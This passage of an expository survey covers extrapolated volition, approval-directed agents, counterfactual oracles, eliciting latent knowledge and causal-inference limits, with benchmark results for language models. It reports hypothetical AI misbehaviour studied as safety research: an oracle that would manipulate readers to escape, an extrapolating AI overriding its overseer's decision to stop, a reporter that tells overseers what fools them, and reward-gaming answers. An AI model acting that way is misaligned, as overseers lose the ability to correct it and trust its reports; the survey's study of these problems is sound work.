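These conditions go well beyond supplying facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the killing from Fred's volition.

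How far to trust an extrapolation depends on three rough measures. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would want a banana only if he didn't have one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI should need less agreement, and accept more distance, for a warning than for an instruction. If our distant future selves would greatly value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that would justify keeping the cheesecakes we have, but not filling our lives with them. If the results are too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. Yudkowsky had doubts about some of this before finishing the essay, and worried that demanding too much agreement would lock in the programmers' first attempt.

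Acting on a distant extrapolation conflicts with corrigibility. If the AI began ploughing up the wheat to make a meadow, Ruth would tell it to stop, but a system that put her extrapolated volition above her decisions would have a reason to continue. Yudkowsky proposes that the system replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated volitions reject it, but an error in the extrapolation could disable that safeguard too. Between people, Yudkowsky favours a stricter rule, under which Fred's decision stands if he has heard the argument and still disagrees.

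### Rating actions instead of outcomes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to make the third reading precise through "indirect normativity", Nick Bostrom's term for describing what is good by describing how to find out. In the general pattern, given in *Indirect decision theory*, the utility of a possible world is how good a person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012), that process involves a simulated person with enormous resources and as much time as she needs. Christiano called this the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

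One difficulty is that nobody could run such a calculation, so the AI would have to reason about its result without running it. Another is that the process might change the person. After a thousand years in a simulation, she might care less about the real world, or decide that the real world was a simulation too.

Christiano's later proposal, approval-directed agents, requires much less. The agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she understood the situation and had a few hours to think, then takes the action with the highest estimate. On Ruth's farm, the agent would leave the field alone. A few hours with the insect counts would change Ruth's mind about spraying, but probably not about growing wheat.

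The agent tries to take actions the overseer would approve of, even if it could find others with better results. In chess, it would play the moves she thinks are good. This limits what it can achieve, but it also makes design mistakes less dangerous. If she rates actions carelessly, she gets a mediocre assistant, whereas a system with the wrong goal might work against her.

The way the overseer rates actions still matters. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If she gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, the agent expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for taking a detour. It therefore crosses, accepting a 1% risk of disaster to save a few minutes. She can prevent this by rating the detour at 0.995 whether or not the bridge will collapse, which beats the 0.99 for crossing. She could also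 rate each action as a choice made without knowing about the bridge. An overseer who has all the facts can thus give the wrong guidance to an agent that lacks them, unless she accounts for its ignorance.

### An oracle that nobody reads

Telling an overseer what she will think can change what she thinks. If an AI tells Ruth that she will have decided on a meadow by spring, she may choose the meadow because of the prediction. An AI rewarded for accuracy would gain by choosing predictions that make themselves true. But people often want a prediction to help them avoid the predicted outcome. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, someone who asks an AI about future risks hopes the answer will help prevent them.

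Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a system to remove this incentive. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. They assume that it is extremely intelligent, that it would like to escape, and that at least one possible answer would lead its readers to release it. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. People ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's profit, and the oracle gives an answer, o.
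2. A random process decides whether to hide the answer. Hiding it is called an erasure, and it happens with a small probability.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read its answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the true value, F, and gives the oracle a score based on how close o was to F.

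The reward is:

R = I × S(F, o)

I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is highest when the answer o equals the expected value of F. One example is −(F − o)². Since the oracle's answer affects its reward only in erasures, its best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure. In that case nobody has read the answer, so it can't have influenced F. If there is no erasure, a manipulative answer might influence its readers, but by then the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero.

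Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with invented companies whose profits depend partly on predictions. Suppose a company would make 6 if nobody saw a prediction. If people see one, the company makes 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. An oracle scored on the public result would do best by predicting 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and the company then makes 7.8. When they trained a small neural network on 26 such companies, its error fell to zero in the erasures, where nobody saw its predictions, but not in the cases where people saw them. The remaining error is by design, because the oracle predicts what would have happened if nobody had seen its prediction.

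Utility indifference went wrong because the system could influence the event it conditioned on. The oracle cannot influence whether an erasure happens, because erasures are random, so the average result in erasures is also the average result of hiding the answer. The oracle's question is therefore interventional, and the oracle can learn to answer it from outcomes alone.

The method works only if the oracle cannot tamper with the scoring system. People must also carry out the measurement after an erasure, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone then tries the treatment. They must not respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world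 model the AI uses for planning. People then never lose a real answer, but the result depends on how accurate the model is.

Ruth could ask such an oracle how highly she would rate the meadow after a week of studying the idea. If the prediction were erased before she saw it, she would spend the week studying the idea and then give her rating. She could not do the same for the idealised Ruth, because nobody could provide the true rating to score the prediction against.

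### The adviser who already knows

Philosophers have studied idealised wishes mainly to explain what is good for a person. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, quotes an early version by Henry Sidgwick, in which a man's good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, the consequences of everything he could do. Such full-information theories base a person's good on what that person wants, but still explain how the person can be wrong about it. Muehlhauser and Helm recommended theories of this type as a starting point for machine ethics.

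Now suppose the grain in Ruth's barn is overheating and could catch fire. To decide whether to wake her, the AI asks whether a fully informed Ruth would want someone to tell her about the grain. She would not, because she would already know, so the AI lets the actual Ruth sleep.

This mistake is a case of the conditional fallacy, which Robert Shope identified in 1978. It occurs when a definition relies on what would be true under some condition, but meeting that condition would change the thing being defined. Ruth needs the warning because she doesn't know about the grain. If she were fully informed, she would have no reason to want it. David Sobel used the same point against Sidgwick's version, arguing that gaining information can be good for us even though our fully informed selves would never want more of it.

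Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids this by turning the informed self into an adviser. In it, we ask what the informed Ruth would want the actual Ruth to want or seek, given the actual Ruth's circumstances. The adviser knows about the grain, but she also knows that the sleeping Ruth doesn't, so she would want the AI to wake her. She would also give up the forty crops, because she knows the actual Ruth could not keep up the rotation for a single season.

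The repair can still go wrong. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, describes someone who most wants never to become less intelligent than she was, and would rather die than decline. Her fully informed self keeps this desire. When that self imagines being in the actual person's condition, she sees a drastic decline from her own and wants to die, even though the actual person has not declined at all. Liz Harman suggested that the informed self should instead want only to be no less intelligent than the actual person is. Another remedy is to ask the informed self what she wants supposing that she is, and always has been, the actual person.

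These fixes handle the example, but each one changes the question the AI has to answer. An engineer who wrote "what she would want if fully informed" into a system would need to know which version to use, and the versions would differ noticeably only in unusual cases.

Information can also change what people want for its own sake. The discussion of the same blog post gives the example of a person who would want to count blades of grass if she learned everything about snails. If this were only a quirk of her psychology, it would be odd to conclude that counting grass was good for her. One reply accepts the conclusion and adds that real people are unlikely to be like this. That makes the example less of a problem for a theory of human good, but an AI with a faulty model of a person might still predict such a desire.

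In the 1990s, Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a deeper doubt about whether anyone could have full information in the relevant sense. To compare two lives, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But life in a closed religious community may feel the way it does partly because its members have never known anything else, and someone who has experienced many other lives can't fully appreciate that. Rosati also questioned why we should defer to the adviser. After absorbing all this experience, the adviser might have so little in common with Ruth that her opinion would carry no special authority over Ruth's life.

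Long reflection, the third reading, may have no single result either. After a year of thinking, Ruth might choose the meadow if she had begun with books on ecology, or keep the wheat if she had begun with her grandfather's diaries. The AI could ask which order she would prefer, but the actual Ruth may have no opinion, or a mistaken one. Asking the Ruth who has finished reflecting is circular, because each version of her is likely to endorse the order that produced her. Yudkowsky's definition is circular in the same way where it requires the AI to extrapolate people's wishes as they would wish them to be extrapolated.

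Ruth would reach some conclusions under almost any method of reflection. Hardly any version of her would want the AI to poison her well, whichever books she read first. Disagreement between the versions therefore undermines prohibitions less than it undermines instructions, which supports Yudkowsky's suggestion that the AI should accept warnings more readily.

### Learning from an overseer who can be fooled

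Designers who avoid idealisation and choose the second reading, what the overseer would say if shown all the facts, still have to train a system to follow it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery. Its predictor takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the security camera will show, and the AI picks plans whose predicted footage looks good to people.

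Some of those plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must somehow account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a part of the system that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on simple cases where they are confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly when a plan is too complicated for them to follow.

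Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's information about the room into terms that people use. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. In the simple cases people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and training does not favour either. When a plan fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

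Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse because the human simulator reproduces them. If people mislabel five of 1,000 cases, the human simulator agrees with every label, while the direct translator disagrees with five. Christiano and colleagues require a training method to work even in the worst case, and they could not rule out that training would produce the human simulator. They do not argue that it necessarily would.

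The human simulator tracks a counterfactual, namely what the person would say if she saw the footage. Its answers change exactly when her beliefs would have been different. The designers wanted a different counterfactual, which is what she would say if she knew what had happened. Similarly, an AI trained on Ruth's past decisions about spraying might learn to predict when she would notice aphids without learning when spraying helps her crop.

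Approval-directed agents face this problem too, because an agent trained on an overseer's ratings can learn to do whatever looks good to her. Christiano planned to strengthen the overseer gradually with AI assistants, using a family of training methods called Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA). *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* separates the idea of such agents from these methods and expresses doubt that the methods would produce them.

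The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss proposals to reward reporters whose answers are more varied or more sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A reporter can earn this reward without being honest. Suppose a person watching the footage would be 99% sure that the diamond was safe. When asked whether it is safe, the reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and answer "no" 1% of the time. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state but carry no information about the diamond. If simulating a person is much easier than translating the predictor's information, this trick is easier too, so a preference for simple or fast reporters would not exclude it.

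EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which took up the problem a few years later, concludes that there is still no sure way to find out what a trained model believes. The most common method is to ask it in some form, but this can't by itself distinguish the two reporters unless the testers know the truth in cases where the overseer would be fooled.

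## Can a system trained on observed data learn counterfactuals at all?

The two reporters in the vault example fit the same training data but disagree about cases the data do not cover. Causal models have the same problem. In their causal hierarchy theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one of Pearl's three levels almost never determine the answers at the next. Observations are generally not enough to work out what would happen if somebody acted, and even experiments usually leave open what would have happened if somebody had acted differently in a case whose outcome is already known.

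"Almost never" here means that if someone picked a structural causal model at random, from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability that a lower level settled everything at a higher level would be zero. More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of every probability at the lower level. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a version of the theorem that uses a different mathematical definition of "almost never".

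### The two gaps

Suppose a survey of 100 people gives these results:

| | Sleep well | Sleep badly |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 40 | 10 |
| Do not exercise | 10 | 40 |

If exercise improves sleep, making everybody exercise could raise the share who sleep well from 50% to 80%. If instead good sleep gives people the energy to exercise, making everybody exercise would leave the share at 50%. Each explanation can reproduce the table exactly, so the survey gives no reason to prefer either. Bareinboim and colleagues show that this first gap exists for every structural causal model, because there is always another model that produces the same observations but gives different answers about interventions.

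A trial would settle the question about exercise, but it would not close the second gap. Treatments 1 and 2 produce the same trial results, although treatment 2 kills ten patients in every hundred who would have lived without it. Bareinboim and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would have died and kill everyone who would have recovered. If a patient took the drug and died, she would have died without it under the first explanation but lived under the second.

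The second gap has exceptions. If one variable copies another, with no background factors involved, experiments settle every counterfactual about them. The same is true of a computer program with no random or hidden inputs, because we can find out what it would have returned for a different input by running it on that input. Such cases have probability zero when someone picks causal models at random, but engineers build them on purpose, so the theorem is a less reliable guide to software than to patients.

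### A network that could be right

The hierarchy theorem limits what neural networks can learn from observations, even though they can approximate any function. Xia and colleagues examine this limit using neural causal models, in which a separate network calculates each variable from its causes and some random numbers between 0 and 1. The random numbers represent the background factors. These models can express any structural causal model, but even a large one trained on plenty of observational data may not learn the correct causal model.

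In the survey example, one neural causal model could calculate sleep from exercise, and another could calculate exercise from sleep. Training adjusts a model to match the data, and both models already do, so further training on the same survey would not favour the correct one. A larger network would not help either, because it can express even more models that fit the data.

Xia and colleagues deal with this by giving the network a causal diagram, which shows which variables can directly affect which others and where there may be hidden common causes. Their algorithm works out whether the diagram and the data together determine the effect of an action, and estimates the effect if they do. With an arrow from exercise to sleep and no hidden common cause, the survey is enough to give the answer of 80%. But whoever draws the diagram has to supply the direction of the arrow.

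### What text adds

Pearl once wrote, in a passage that Xia and colleagues quote, that deep-learning systems "will never be able to answer questions about interventions" if they use only observational data and have no causal model. Language models probably do not meet this condition. Their training text is observational in the sense that it records what people happened to write, but it includes reports of experiments. A model trained only on survey data on exercise and sleep could not tell whether exercise improves sleep, but it could repeat the finding of a randomised trial if it had also read about one. Training text also includes explanations of mechanisms, such as how an allergic reaction kills, which records of outcomes leave out.

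Text is a weaker source for counterfactuals about individuals. A doctor who writes that a patient would have lived without treatment 2 has inferred this from her understanding of the disease, not observed it. A language model trained on many such statements can learn how doctors reach these conclusions, but it will also learn any mistakes they share. It might then resemble the human simulator, which reports what people would believe rather than what is true.

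Training a model to predict the next word also rewards it for using any helpful clue, whether or not the clue is a cause. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) studied this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The training sequences listed values from an artificial causal graph. Each value depended on its direct causes, and its sign was then randomly flipped with a small probability, such as 10%.

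Suppose the causes of a value produce 5. If the network sees only those causes, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−5) = 4. If an effect of the value appears earlier in the sequence, it may show that the sign was reversed, and the best prediction is then close to −5. Arpit proves that using effects in this way reduces training error but increases the error in predicting what the causes alone would produce. Always listing causes before effects was not enough to solve the problem.

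Abduction legitimately uses effects as evidence, but doing so is a mistake when the question is what the causes generally produce, because a reversed sign in one case is then irrelevant. Arpit's remedy adds copies of the training sequences in which the direct causes keep their values and everything else changes. Networks trained this way learned to rely on the causes. But making the copies requires knowing which values are the causes, much as Xia and colleagues' method requires a causal diagram.

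### Learning to experiment by imitation

A system can close the first gap by acting. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes online learning as a setting where an agent tries out policies in its actual environment and observes the outcomes, which gives it interventional data. In the first and longest stage of training, a language model usually just predicts text that others have written, without acting. Some critics conclude that language models repeat causal facts from that text and cannot apply them to anything new.

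In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether passive training could prepare a system to discover causes for itself. They compared this to learning to be a scientist by reading a textbook about past experiments. In their main task, every episode had five variables, A to E, connected by a new causal graph. An expert program set each variable in turn and observed what changed. It was then told which variable to maximise and chose the best intervention. The agent learned only by imitating records of the expert's actions.

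In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the hardest tests, changing D was the best way to raise E. The agent experimented, detected the new link and used it, earning close to the maximum reward. Simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E or relying on correlations, could have earned some of this reward. However, the agent's choices matched the expert's strategy significantly better than they matched any of these rules.

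In a version with ten variables, only five mattered in each episode, and a cue marked which ones. The agent learned to experiment on just those five, even in combinations that had not appeared in training. Lampinen and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. It could apply the strategy to new cases when its prompt included a few example experiments with explanations and reasoning.

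These results are compatible with the hierarchy theorem. The agent learned a procedure for finding causal links from passive data, but it did not learn from that data that D affects E. To find that link, it gathered interventional data itself during the test, and follow-up experiments confirmed that observing alone was not enough. Every record in its training data also came from an expert that already knew how to experiment. The procedure it learned could close only the first gap.

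### Inferring a hidden background factor

Answering counterfactual questions also requires abduction. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on a task that requires it. Each sequence contained pairs of numbers, x and y, generated by y = βx + u. The slope β was the same throughout a sequence, but the background factor u, which they call noise, was different for each pair. The model then had to predict what y would have been in one specified pair if x had been different.

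Suppose the pairs show that β is 2, and the question is what y would have been for the pair x = 3, y = 7 if x had been 5. The noise must have been 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, so y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. If the noise averages zero, a system that skipped abduction would answer 10, the average value of y when x is 5.

After seeing enough pairs, the transformer came close to the smallest possible error. Older networks that read a sequence one step at a time also learned the task but needed more pairs to do it well. Networks without attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer copy information from earlier in a sequence, did no better than guessing the average. Deeper transformers did better than shallow ones with the same number of attention units, and more varied training data improved accuracy, even on data from a different distribution. The method also worked for some nonlinear formulas and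 for noise that multiplied the result instead of adding to it.

Two features make this task easier than the medical one. First, Miller and colleagues trained the networks on correct counterfactual answers, which they could calculate because they had generated the noise. Observed pairs alone would not have been enough. Suppose the noise is symmetric around zero, and in a second world its sign is reversed whenever x is negative. The two worlds produce the same pairs and the same experimental results. But if x had been −5 in the example, y would have been −9 in the first world and −11 in the second. A network can learn which is right from the training answers, but no hospital has such answers for its patients.

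Second, anyone who knows the formula can calculate the noise exactly from x and y. Miller and colleagues prove that whenever this is possible, a counterfactual question reduces to a calculation on observed values. It isn't possible in the treatment example, where we can infer from a death after treatment 2 that the patient was allergic, but not whether he would have recovered without treatment. The experiment is good evidence that transformers can perform abduction when they have learned the right causal model, but it does not show that they could find that model from observations.

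Further assumptions can sometimes select a model, but knowing the causal diagram and that there are no hidden common causes is not always enough. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) gives an example. A background factor u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and a treated person's outcome is u. An untreated person's outcome is u − 1 in one model and −u in another. Untreated outcomes are spread evenly between −1 and 0 in both, so the two models produce the same distribution of data. But an untreated person whose outcome was −0.9 would have had an outcome of 0.1 with treatment under the first model and 0.9 under the second.

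If we assume that a higher u always means a better outcome, only the first model is possible. People then keep their rank, so whoever does worst without treatment also does worst with it. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that, under certain conditions, an assumption like this makes counterfactuals identifiable when there is a single background factor. With several factors, counterfactuals are not identifiable in general without stronger assumptions. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman also offer a way to estimate how wrong a learned model's counterfactual answers could be.

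The assumption can be wrong, however. Of the 50 patients in every 100 who would recover untreated, ten die if given treatment 2. If patients kept their rank, all 50 would be among the 80 who recover with the treatment, and it would harm nobody.

### What capable agents must have learned

Another approach infers what an agent must have learned from how well it performs. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, measure performance by regret, the gap between an agent's expected utility and the best achievable. They consider agents that keep their regret low when someone intervenes on the environment. The agent is told what the intervention was but can't retrain afterwards.

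Suppose an agent can bet that a randomly chosen person from the survey sleeps well, and the bet is worth taking only if the chance of that is above 65%. Someone makes a fraction q of the people exercise, stops the rest from exercising, and tells the agent q. If exercise improves sleep, the chance of good sleep is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), so an agent that always bets correctly will bet only when q is above 75%. If sleep affects exercise and not the other way round, the chance stays at 50% and the agent will never bet. Anyone watching its bets as q varies could therefore work out which way the causation runs.

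Richens and Everitt generalise this method in their proof. They find the mixtures of interventions at which the agent's best decision changes, and use them to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the agent's utility. This works for almost all decision problems of the type they study. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors roughly proportional to the agent's regret. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose actions with low regret.

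They give the example of a doctor who assesses patients' risks and moves to a ward where everyone has received a particular treatment. She can't make random decisions to see what happens. To assess these patients well, she must already know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases relate to their symptoms. To adapt as well as she does, a medical AI would need similar knowledge.

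The theorem has several limits:

- The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. One that copes with fewer may have learned only part of the causal model.
- The agent's decisions must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. Assessing a patient's risk meets this condition, but treating the patient does not.
- The theorem does not guarantee that training will produce a causal model. If the training data can't settle whether exercise affects sleep, no training method can guarantee an agent that bets well at every value of q.
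- The reconstructed model answers interventional questions only, so it would not distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2.

### Agents that change their environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do change their environment. The agents can observe the environment fully and receive goals that may require many steps. For example, a robot might have to push a door 100 times when each push has a 30% chance of opening it. Before starting, the robot must commit to one of two goals, having the door open at most k times or more than k times. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, switching at around 30. The switching point reveals the opening rate implicit in the robot's policy.

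Suppose the agent achieves every goal of up to n steps with at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance of success. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the error in the estimate recovered from the agent's choices is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.02 when n is 1,001. An agent that can pursue long goals must therefore have learned accurate predictions, even if it often fails, but an agent that only pursues immediate results need not have learned any. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens, Abel and colleagues recovered accurate predictions even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

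These predictions describe what follows an action, but they don't show how two things that occur at the same time affect each other. An agent could predict tomorrow's exercise and sleep from today's without knowing which influences the other. The proof also shows only that the agent's policy contains the predictive information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, add that a prediction based on an action is interventional only if the action was random or no unmeasured factor influenced both the action and the outcome. Otherwise, an agent that learned from prescription records could mistake the effect of doctors' good choice of patients for an effect of the drug. They also cite *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), which extends Richens and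 Everitt's result to decisions that affect the environment.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches similar conclusions from weaker assumptions. The agent needs low regret only on average, and it may choose its actions partly at random. An agent that can't fully observe its environment must still have a memory that distinguishes situations with different prospects, although its behaviour may no longer reveal the underlying probabilities.

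Nayebi also proves that this approach cannot determine counterfactuals in general. Even if an agent performs perfectly on every test goal and its choices reveal the exact effect of every action, those choices do not determine what a different action would have led to in the same case. That depends on how background factors connect the outcomes of different actions, which the tests never measure. The exception is again an environment without chance, where each action has only one possible result.

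### What remains for experiments

Counterfactual answers cannot be derived from outcome data alone, without assumptions about how the data were produced. Bareinboim and colleagues say that their theorem to this effect is not a general impossibility result, since much of causal inference consists of finding modest assumptions that are enough. Every AI system makes assumptions, because its architecture and training favour some models over others that fit the data equally well, and text can supply further assumptions. Whether a particular system's assumptions are right for a particular question has to be tested by experiment, preferably on cases where the tester knows the true causal model.

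Some alignment properties depend less on these assumptions than others do. Hudson's corrigible goals and the counterfactual oracle need only predictions of what an intervention will do, which a system can learn by experiment. But a system can't learn by experiment what Dana would have wanted this year if her adviser had said nothing, because the adviser has already spoken.

A system that has learned the right causal model may still have the wrong goal. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can use the same causal model to pursue any objective defined on its variables. Training a system to perform well in changing conditions encourages it to learn what causes what, but doesn't make its objective account for harm or manipulation, and the earlier proof about factual objectives shows that leaving harm out can be dangerous. If the adviser could accurately predict which words would leave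 Dana's wishes unchanged, it could use the same model to find the words that would change them most.

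## How well do language models answer counterfactual questions, and by what means?

The small transformers that Miller and colleagues trained learned abduction from thousands of correct answers to one kind of question. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether general-purpose language models can do anything similar. That year, Kıcıman and colleagues reported high accuracy on counterfactual questions, which He (2026), *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, gives as 92%. Also in 2023, Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots" that recite causal facts from their training text. The score is consistent with either view because the questions used commonsense and synthetic scenarios, and a model trained on enough text about everyday causes may not need to reason to answer them. Two of Kıcıman's co-authors, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan, later worked with Vashishtha and colleagues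 on a test where recitation would not help.

None of the studies below tested the strongest models available in December 2026, so the scores they report are better evidence of the errors models make than of how well the best models now perform.

### One program, with a value hidden or revealed

In October 2025, Vashishtha and colleagues tested models on pairs of questions, one counterfactual and one interventional, about short Python programs. Both ask what a run would have returned with a different input, x, but only the interventional question includes the number r. The models can't run the code, so they have to work through it themselves.

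One program keeps two running totals, both starting at zero. It counts from 0 up to x − 1, and at each count c it does the following:

1. It adds r + c to the first total.
2. It adds 2c to the second total.
3. If the first total is now larger than the second, it subtracts 5 from the first.

At the end it adds the two totals, divides by 5 and rounds down. A run with x = 10 returned 36. What would it have returned with x = 8?

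The second total doesn't depend on r, and after ten counts it is 90. For the program to return 36, the two totals must add up to between 180 and 184, so the first must be between 90 and 94. If r is 8 the first total ends at 85, and if r is 10 it ends at 95. If r is 9, it ends at 90:

| Count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First total | 4 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 30 | 39 | 49 | 60 | 72 | 90 |
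| Second total | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 30 | 42 | 56 | 72 | 90 |

With x = 8 the program stops after count 7, when the totals are 60 and 56. They add up to 116, so it would have returned 23.

Sometimes several values of r fit the observed run, for instance when the program returns only the remainder after a division. The model then has to list every possible answer. The table shows how often three models gave exactly the right list in the counterfactual version.

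| Model | If-else programs | Longer if-else programs | Three hidden values | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 32.9% | 41.7% | 4.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 74.4% |

Vashishtha and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 25 to 40% from the interventional to the counterfactual questions for models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. o4-mini, which was nearly perfect when the hidden values were revealed, lost only about 10 points on the longer if-else programs but more than 50 on programs with three hidden values. They also write that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, got less than half of the counterfactual questions right, but o4-mini scored that low on only one of the four kinds of program.

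The gap also appeared in word problems. In one, catering trays cost $68 each, with a 14% discount and an unstated service fee per tray, and six trays come to $353.88. The fee must be 50 cents, so eleven trays would have cost $648.78. GPT-4o solved 93.1% of such problems when the fee was given and 68.6% when the model had to infer it. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 95.1% and 82.2%.

Part of the gap may come from arithmetic errors rather than difficulty with counterfactuals, because inferring r takes more calculation than being given it, and each extra step can introduce a mistake. To separate the two explanations, Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini grade the models' written reasoning, with one mark for planning (inferring r first, then applying it to the new input) and another for calculating correctly. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family calculated better but did not plan better, and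 the 7-billion-parameter model got higher planning marks than the 32-billion-parameter one on three of the four kinds of program. One solution assumed that r was 3 because the problem would otherwise be too complex, which is a failure of abduction, not arithmetic. But the grading scheme also gives the lowest planning mark to a solution that starts by trying values of r one after another, which is a slow but valid way to infer r, so the marks probably understate how many solutions attempted abduction.

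### Teaching by imitation and by reward

Vashishtha and colleagues then tried to teach the skill to three small Qwen2.5 models, using only if-else programs. One method was imitation, in which the models learned to reproduce a stronger model's written reasoning on 5,500 problems. The other was reinforcement learning, in which each model wrote its own solutions and earned a reward whenever its final answer was exactly right. These are the exact-match scores of the 7-billion-parameter model:

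| Training | If-else programs | Longer if-else programs | Three hidden values | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 28.2% | 17.9% | 3.3% |
| Imitation | 59.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.8% | 58.3% | 36.3% | 8.1% |

Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning carries over to new kinds of problem but imitation does not. Their results for imitation are a little better than this suggests, because it helped with longer programs and slightly with several hidden values. It failed on while loops and on the word problems, where reinforcement learning improved models of every size. On unfamiliar programs, the models trained by imitation tended to stop using abduction and revert to guessing values or splitting the problem into needless cases.

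Reinforcement learning produced the highest planning scores on every kind of program, but the 7-billion-parameter model trained this way still solved only 8.1% of the while loops. Many of its remaining errors were miscalculations within a sound plan. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 44.4% of the familiar if-else programs after imitation and only 20.2% after reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning gave better results on the other three kinds.

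This reward requires correct answers, which programs can supply because anyone can rerun them with the same r. Hospitals have no such answers, so the method could help a medical system only if a model that learned to infer hidden factors in code also did so in medicine. The transfer from code to word problems is encouraging, but word problems are still similar to code because they also have a formula and an exact answer.

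### From programs to prose

Most counterfactual questions that people care about come in ordinary language. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 short passages. The questions cover what caused an event, what a new action would lead to, and what would have happened if something earlier had been different. In one passage, a man has a blocked heart artery, and the counterfactual question is whether less of his heart muscle would have died if doctors had found the blockage at his first screening.

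| Model | Causes | New actions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |

Guessing among the five options would score 20%. The decline can't be due to the passages, which are the same for all three kinds of question. Memory can't have helped the models much, because Li, Huang and colleagues dropped every pair of events that several leading models could recognise as cause and effect without the passage. On the harder questions, the models tended to go wrong by departing from the passage.

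However, the passage determines the answers to some questions more firmly than others. Answers to questions about causes come directly from the passage's existing annotations. For the other two kinds, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers and people checked them, which leaves more room for reasonable readers to disagree. Disputable answers may account for some of the 20-point decline.

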